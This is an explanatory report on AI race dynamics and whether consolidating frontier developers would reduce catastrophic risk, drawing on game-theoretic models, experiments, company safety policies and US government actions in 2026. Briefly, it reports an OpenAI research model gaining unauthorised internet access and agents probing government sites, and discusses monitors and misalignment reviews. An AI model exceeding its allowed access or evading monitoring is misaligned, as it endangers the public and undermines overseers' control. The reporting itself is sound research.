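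The model's payoffs count only what happens to the firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every firm gets the same payoff of zero in a disaster. That is reasonable for an accident that kills everyone, but it leaves out harm to people who own no part of any firm, which a lone developer might also ignore.

### When information makes things worse

The leader in the calculation above cuts its safety because everyone knows how close the runner-up is. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 1, this ignorance lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. When a team doesn't know its position, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning but adds danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway.

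More teams can sometimes be safer. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take full precautions and only weak ones cut corners. When differences in capability matter far more than the speed lost to safety, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, the formulas give a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. This is a limited exception to the case for merging, since it arises where the risk is already low.

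### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

A lab may rush because it wants to win, or because others will bear part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes. In Gan's model, labs compete for commercial leadership, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to get it (the "contest"). A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, so each of three equal labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and ignores the rest (the "hazard externality").

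The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

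A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of the danger, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5, totaling about 8.3% a month. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

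| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

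Removing the contest while keeping the hazard externality lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The two forces reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger is also three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

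Gan assumes the 75% starting risk and the 18-month takeoff, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets *κ* so that three racing labs spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs race at the assumed speed. The calculation is most useful for showing how much the result depends on the starting risk.

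Gan studies a common rule, not a merger, but with one lab the formula reduces to *r*, so a merged lab that kept the whole industry's profits would choose the same pace as labs under a common rule. A merger is therefore unnecessary if somebody can enforce the rule. Gan also finds that labs would slow to that pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead, although real publication would help foreign rivals too.

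The 6% is hard to believe as a forecast because a real project would have to spend almost none of its computing power on capability research for nearly six years. The 12-month limit is closer to the position of a national project with a foreign rival. Under that limit, the merger would lower the risk from 75% to 47%, a large reduction that still leaves most of the risk.

Voluntary restraint reduces the risk less. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Extra safety spending also has a limited effect. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety audits, and finds that raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder.

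### Fewer firms, or more money for each

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different model, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous when it arrives.

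In one game-theoretic model of a race to AGI, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of extra resources on safety depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than this number. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but with many it makes AGI more dangerous. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This counts against the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's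 recommended plan, which would give American companies more money without merging them. It is more favorable to MacAskill's coalition project, which would combine a merger with much larger budgets.

In the model, a government project that put safety before speed could also encourage private firms to slow down, even without a merger, and so could one firm's credible promise to be careful. Gan is less hopeful about such promises. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up after a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value.

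Instead of merging competing developers, governments could change the developers' costs. Gan cites a 2023 working paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager on two such tools, compute prices and safety subsidies. These would be easier than a merger to introduce gradually and to reverse, but every developer would still have to worry about a rival.

### Rivals that can watch each other

In the models so far, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can respond to their rivals, which sometimes lets them restrain each other without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research, rises at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once either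 firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. Each firm's profit increases with its own capability at a rate *α* and decreases with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

Suppose the two firms start level at the threshold and the rate of disaster above it is a constant *λ*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain an arrangement where both keep pace with safety research, because either would gain by racing ahead. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms won't race permanently, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival always raced. Between these two values, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. Both prefer to keep pace, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race.

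With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh don't include a merger, but their profit formula implies that its effect would depend on whether the merged firm kept both product lines. If it kept both and advanced them together, its profits would grow at *α* − *β*, and it would prefer the safe pace whenever *λ* was above 0.5. That would rule out the bad outcome between the two cutoffs. If it closed one of the programmes, its profits would grow at the full rate *α* because no rival would reduce them, and it would prefer to race until *λ* reached 1. At a *λ* of 0.9, two rivals might hold each other back while this merged firm raced.

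*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), compares two rival firms directly with a monopolist. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each sees at once when the other stops, they never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and they may go further, by an amount that depends on profits. When a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same proportion however advanced the firm is, the rivals stop exactly where the monopolist does.

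Competition does more harm in this model when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. Each firm wants proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself, so both go further than they would if they found out instantly. If the delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. A merger would remove the uncertainty about what the rival is doing, but good monitoring would too, without putting the technology under one owner.

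Hidden work causes a similar problem in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A firm can build up a lead with internal models before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough. Information reduces risk in this model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can punish it. It increases risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that knows a rival is close can work out how much safety it must give up, and nobody can respond afterwards.

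### When states would hold back anyway

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a common objection to slowing down holds, namely that any state that does so will lose to one that doesn't, depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be. In the paper's model, two states compete to build superintelligence. Each can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take full precautions. One of the states still wins in the end, so pausing doesn't mean giving up.

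A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C* to both. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the advantage of winning. Consider two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and a small lead has a large effect on who wins (the paper's uncertainty setting of 0.1). The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
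- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the two states trusted each other, a catastrophe only twice as bad as victory is good would therefore be enough for a mutual pause to hold. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. If a joint project shared the gains equally, *W* would be 0, and neither state would have any reason to race, however small *C* was. Foreign shareholding of the kind Bostrom proposes would also lower *W*, though not to 0.

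Getting both states to pause can be harder when one is ahead. If the leader's capability advantage is 0.3, it wins about 95% of the time when both pause, and in the model it pauses at any positive *C*. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless *C* is above about 3.9. Similarly, a large lead could make a project careful, but a holdout state with little chance of winning safely may still risk racing.

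Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and government summits as signs that governments increasingly worry about losing control. These are evidence of concern, but not evidence that any government puts *C* above the threshold.

### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another argument for merging is that it leaves fewer projects that could cause a disaster. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single, equally careful project would have a 10% chance. This would be true even if the five projects were not racing each other.

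The projects' chances of failure are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods and copy each other's ideas, so they may all miss the same flaw. If the five projects would all succeed or all fail together, the total risk would be 10%, and merging them would not reduce it. If there is instead a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five fail, and the rest of each project's 10% risk is independent, the total is about 28%. A near miss at one project might also make the others more careful, which would lower the total further.

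The models above differ on which projects contribute to the danger, and this affects how much a merger reduces it. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger depends only on the most advanced technology, so a second project at the same level adds none. Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the winner's AI. Roussel and colleagues do the same, but acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. Gan's main calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, but Gan also tries giving each lab a fixed danger of its own. In that version, total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five, although each lab may slow down.

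A single project that trains five models in succession, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, also has a 41% chance of at least one disaster. If the risk per run stays the same, merging five projects lowers the total risk only if the merged project does fewer dangerous training runs than the five would have done between them.

### Experiments with people and language models

People don't always play games as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had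 a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results didn't support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just statistically significant after controlling for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without that control (*p*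 = 0.113).

The experiment fits the idea that people cut corners when their rivals do. But every participant always had one rival, so it can't show what happens when rivals merge. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, so players didn't have to fear a rival's recklessness as developers of dangerous AI would. In several of the models, this shared danger makes restraint possible.

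Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player game with seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, whereas the people varied widely. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, which fitted no common pattern in about half of its games, but its mix of strategies still differed from the people's.

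The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Rewording the game without changing its rules could also change how it played. Results like these are weak evidence of what a government or a company would do.

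Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which comes closer to testing consolidation. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed between models. With no personality added to its prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-taking personality, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Neither experiment merged competitors during a race or included a developer with no rivals, so the prediction that a lone developer would choose safety remains untested in the laboratory.

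## How competing developers treat safety now

In the formal models, a developer with a close rival cuts back its safety work. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both stated in writing how a rival's conduct could change their precautions. In 2026 OpenAI also twice stopped part of its work for safety reasons, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

### Rules that depend on rivals

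The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its rules, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the other developer's.

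Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it sets no other minimum for the company's safeguards. If every company had the same clause, one reckless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks. In August it announced plans to revise the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed. OpenAI also tightened its requirements that month.

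Anthropic has gone further in tying its rules to what its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever others do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter ones "unilaterally".

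Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with commitments that depend on what it knows about its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

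| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
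| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | To consider a pause, with no fixed commitment |

The commitment in the first row closely resembles the argument for a single project. Anthropic promises to use any lead it has over competitors for safety, and to stop doing so when the lead runs out. A merger that removed its competitors would trigger this commitment. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it. Anthropic has revised it four times since the February rewrite.

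The two companies' rules also differ in how they handle uncertainty about rivals, with OpenAI's favouring caution and Anthropic's favouring flexibility. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it confirms that the danger has changed. Anthropic's strictest commitments begin only when it has good evidence about its competitors, which may be hard to get because developers keep their strongest models private for a time.

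Anthropic's policy also suggests that competition can make safety harder. For its most dangerous category of model, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model weights. Under a credible industry-wide safety regime, developers wouldn't need to guard against theft by each other. A merger might have a similar effect, although hostile states outside it would still want the weights.

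These clauses show that both companies expect racing pressure to matter. They are weaker evidence of how much it matters already, because Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". A company that only wanted more freedom could also cite racing pressure. As a check on this, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the danger from other developers' models.

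### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause mainly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed those jobs one by one. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

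OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It did give one for monitoring, in which automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI estimates that this uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If both draw on the same fixed supply, monitoring takes about a sixth of it. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is a continuing handicap of the kind Bostrom described, and a rival that did without it could run more experiments with the same computers.

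Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the split could put the two companies on different release schedules as both were preparing to go public.

It isn't clear that any rival gained from the two-week pause. Astra was on sale by early September, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, citing its two profitable quarters in a row and its planned share sale, but these are weak evidence of the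 pause's effect.

The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. When OpenAI resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

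The second pause lasted 11 days, which is the clearest measure of how much it set OpenAI back. The setback may have been smaller than that suggests, because computers that aren't training models can serve customers, and OpenAI had been short of computers for that.

Anthropic has also slowed down unilaterally. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, and a senior product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

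So a developer in a close race can stop for a while. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, far shorter than the four-month programme in the invented example. They also followed incidents caused by OpenAI's own systems, and the company had selfish reasons to prevent a repeat. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI would give up several months to deal with a danger that hadn't yet appeared, or one that would fall mostly on other people. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, which would make sense if he thought OpenAI would lose too much by taking a longer pause alone.

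### Why the risk was low in 2026

Being careful is easier while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. That weakness seems to be the main reason the risk was low in the summer of 2026, according to an outside review of Anthropic's risk report by METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was true as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on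 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light, since it used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's own argument also relies on limited capability. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious damage unnoticed.

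If the reviewers are right, developers haven't yet faced the hardest choice between safety and speed. A company can keep the risk low without spending much while its models can't cause a catastrophe. Once its models can, it will need safeguards that work against a capable system and evidence that those safeguards work, and both could take far longer than two weeks. A safe year under competition is therefore weak evidence that competing developers will keep the risk low later.

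That point may be close. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The race to the top

Competition could also push developers towards safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". If one company shows that it can build AI carefully and still make money, customers, employees and governments may expect the same of its rivals. Those rivals then have to compete on safety as well as capability. On this view, a merger would remove a source of good practice. Forethought warned of this when it listed the benefits of rivals scrutinising each other.

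Some good practices have spread. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and several other developers now have similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies features they share, including conditions for halting development and procedures for testing a model's full abilities. According to GovAI, such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivalry wasn't the only cause, since 16 companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

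Developers have also let outsiders look more closely at their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further in September by offering outside evaluators permanent access, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

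But competition limits what those outsiders can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, but readers couldn't check most of the best evidence for them. A single project would have no domestic competitors to hide such evidence from, although fear of foreign spies might make it just as secretive.

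Anthropic's record is the best test of the race to the top, because the company has built its strategy around the idea. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Amodei defended that record against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei listed safety measures that had lost the company money or goodwill, including support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

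Calvin's list of contrary evidence included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of the commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei called the first two ordinary business and defended ending the commitment as necessary for flexibility. Both lists are probably accurate. A company can spend heavily on precautions and still do what it must to stay ahead.

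The race-to-the-top theory gives a developer a reason to stay in front. Amodei argues that a company sets standards far more effectively from the frontier, and one of Calvin's complaints was about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has to keep up with its rivals to influence them, so it will resist any precaution that would make it fall behind. Anthropic's policy reflects the same limit. When a competitor finds a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it, but doesn't promise to wait until it has. The race to the top should therefore work best for measures that are cheap or quick to copy, such as published policies and better filters, while a single project would matter more for measures that take months.

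Amodei has since concluded, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that investing in risk prevention isn't enough and that developers must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, but doubted that companies racing for customers and investors should police themselves.

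In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), a harsher critic, is unsure whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone because it expects to do so more safely than its competitors. But So8res is confident that a company that takes on this responsibility has an even greater one, to do everything it can to change the circumstances. By that standard, the number of safety measures matters less than how hard the company works for a general slowdown, through government agreements or otherwise.

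### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised a private form of consolidation. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It made this promise because it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

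In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to a promise by the runner-up to have no enmity towards a careful leader. If enmity (*e*) is zero, the runner-up never gains by overtaking, so the leader can take full precautions however small its lead. The promise also complements the first of Anthropic's commitments. If OpenAI stopped competing and nobody else was close, Anthropic would have the clear lead that its policy requires it to use for safety.

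Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, and if it thought it was ahead, it would never have to consider the question. The leader would also have to believe OpenAI's promise to withdraw before it could risk slowing down. Even if OpenAI withdrew, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would remain in the race, so the lead might still be short.

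OpenAI has kept competing, whether or not the clause still formally applies. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling rival models and preparing to list their shares. A listing would make the clause harder to honor, because new shareholders would own part of a company that might have to give up its lead to a competitor.

### What the same company would do without rivals

Anthropic blames competition for the loss of its pause pledge, but admits that it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. A monopolist with the same problem might have loosened the pledge too. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for three months in August, or built Astra more slowly and had no need to pause. It might also have done less for safety, because there would have been no competitor to make it look reckless.

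Comparing the two companies doesn't show how either would treat safety without a rival, because each has the other. A large change in their positions would be better evidence. For example, if Anthropic gained a clear lead with a highly capable model, its policy would require it to delay, and outsiders might be able to see whether it did. But Anthropic would still expect its rivals to catch up, so a project with a legal monopoly could behave quite differently.

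## How far governments have moved toward consolidation

By early December 2026, no government had given one project a monopoly on frontier AI or merged its leading developers. The United States had threatened to commandeer one company's model, discussed owning shares in several companies, and persuaded six of them to sign a voluntary safety accord. It had also begun talking to China about AI accidents. These steps give governments more influence over developers but would do very little to stop them from racing.

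A government can buy stakes in AI companies without merging them. If it bought half of OpenAI, half of Anthropic and half of Google DeepMind, all three could keep racing each other.

### The Defense Production Act

The most obvious legal tool in the United States is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years. The best-known power lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The president can also control the allocation of scarce materials, services and facilities, which could in principle include computing power. President Biden used a third power, to demand information, in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January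 2025.

A less famous section of the Act may matter more for racing, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could otherwise face such a suit for restricting competition. Officials would have to argue that a slowdown served national defence, but if they succeeded, the developers could coordinate without merging.

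The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to seize property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A forced merger of AI companies would therefore probably need a new law.

The scope of the government's power over orders is contested. A broad reading would let it order a company to build or alter a model to its specification, while a narrow one would only give it priority in buying what the company already sells. The Commerce Department's rules support the narrow reading, because they let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. An order for a model with its usage limits removed could fall under either exception. But the executive branch wrote these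 rules and could change them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while invoking the Act would treat Claude as essential to it.

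In the end, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, but the government did not use the Act. The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said included limits on the same two uses. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who decides how the military uses a finished model. Neither proposed using the Act to slow development or merge companies. Still, competition shaped the outcome, because the Pentagon could drop Anthropic while OpenAI was available. A company that insists on a restriction can lose the customer to a rival, much as a company that pauses development can lose its lead. A single project would remove that threat, but if the government ran it, no separate company could refuse to let the military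 use a model in a particular way.

### Shares for the public

The day after OpenAI's agreement, Altman answered questions on X, including some about nationalisation. He wrote that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't look likely on the current trajectory. Taken literally, that supports a national project, though he didn't give racing as the reason.

According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government take a stake in AI companies. By June 2026, his talks with officials centred on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for every household.

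On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require the largest AI firms to pay a one-time tax of 50% on their stock, in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans voting rights, seats on company boards and dividends (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Three days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing".

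Neither politician justified this as a way to slow a race. Trump said that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Sanders also wanted to share the gains, and to let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had been warning other executives that nationalisation was coming, and blamed companies that boasted about replacing workers with AI.

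Public ownership might affect racing anyway. Suppose three companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. A fund that owns half of each company gets $50 billion whichever one wins. Each company's private owners get $50 billion if it wins and nothing if it loses. The fund therefore has no financial reason to want one company to overtake another, and would gain from making all of them more careful. However, half the votes would let the fund block shareholder resolutions but not pass them. Shareholders seldom vote on the pace of training, so the fund's influence would depend on its board seats. It would also have as much reason as any other investor to beat a company it didn't own, such as a Chinese one.

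The voluntary version would do less to reduce racing pressure and could increase it. A government that paid households a dividend from AI profits would have a reason to keep those profits growing, and might hesitate to order a pause that would cut them. If it paid the companies for its shares, they would also have more money to race with.

Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. They include Intel and GlobalFoundries, which both make chips for other companies and remain separate companies.

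### Who objects, and on what grounds

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He thought a central government AI would be more dangerous than a central bank's digital currency, because it could be used to rewrite history, monitor people on a massive scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks did not question the race with China, but he thought winning it would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

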